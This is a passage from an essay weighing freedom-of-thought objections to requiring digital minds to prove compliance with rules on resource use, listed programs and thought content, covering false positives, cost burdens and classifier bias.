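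The risk to innocent people would grow much faster. If an innocent person had a 99% chance of going a year without being falsely flagged under one rule, that chance would fall to about 37% under 100 such rules with independent errors. A legislature could slow this growth by making every rule expire after a few years unless it voted to renew it. But this safeguard would depend on politics, because a proof system works equally well for good and bad rules.

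### Unequal burdens

Requiring proofs at current costs would leave the poorest digital people switched off for most of the year. If the overseer instead penalised them for missing proofs, it would be punishing them for poverty, since a richer person with the same thoughts could pay for the proofs and avoid the penalty.

Mistakes could also be more common for some minds than for others. Shaheed cites a 2018 study in which some emotion-recognition systems wrongly labeled Black faces as angry twice as often as white faces. A classifier trained mainly on one kind of digital mind could misclassify others, such as emulations of people with unusual brains.

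Biological people would escape the requirement because their brains leave no computational trace that a proof could cover. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They accept that different rules may be necessary where digital minds can do things that biological minds can't, such as copy themselves easily. On this view, an overseer could justify requiring proofs from minds that can house other minds, but not from all digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs that it restricts for public safety. Innocent digital people who had to pay for proofs would have a stronger claim to compensation.

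### Comparing the three rules

The freedom of thought objection is weakest against the resource rule. Training another mind affects someone besides the thinker, and the limit is the same whatever the person believes. A person who stays well below the limit has no reason to avoid any subject. They still lose the right to remain silent, but they are certifying something closer to a tax return than to a statement of belief.

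How strongly the objection applies to the listed-program rule depends on which programs are listed. Banning a few programs for designing nerve agents leaves almost all thinking untouched, but banning programs for analysing government records could steer political opinion. It also matters whether running a program counts as thinking. Restricting the software on a human chemist's computer isn't generally considered thought control, but a digital chemist might run the same software as part of their own mind.

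McCarthy-Jones argues that biological people also do some of their thinking in notebooks, search queries and conversations with chatbots, and that the law should protect this exploratory thinking as strongly as thoughts in the head. If that is right, even the biological chemist may have a claim to protection.

The objection is strongest for the content rule. This rule makes having an idea punishable, gives people a reason to avoid whole subjects, and relies on a classifier that will sometimes wrongly flag innocent people. The danger of a weapon that could kill thousands may still justify the rule for a few highly capable minds, preferably as a condition of access to something they could do without. A rule against abusing conscious beings in one's own imagination would also restrict the content of thought, but it is better justified because it protects victims who have no other way to get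 help.
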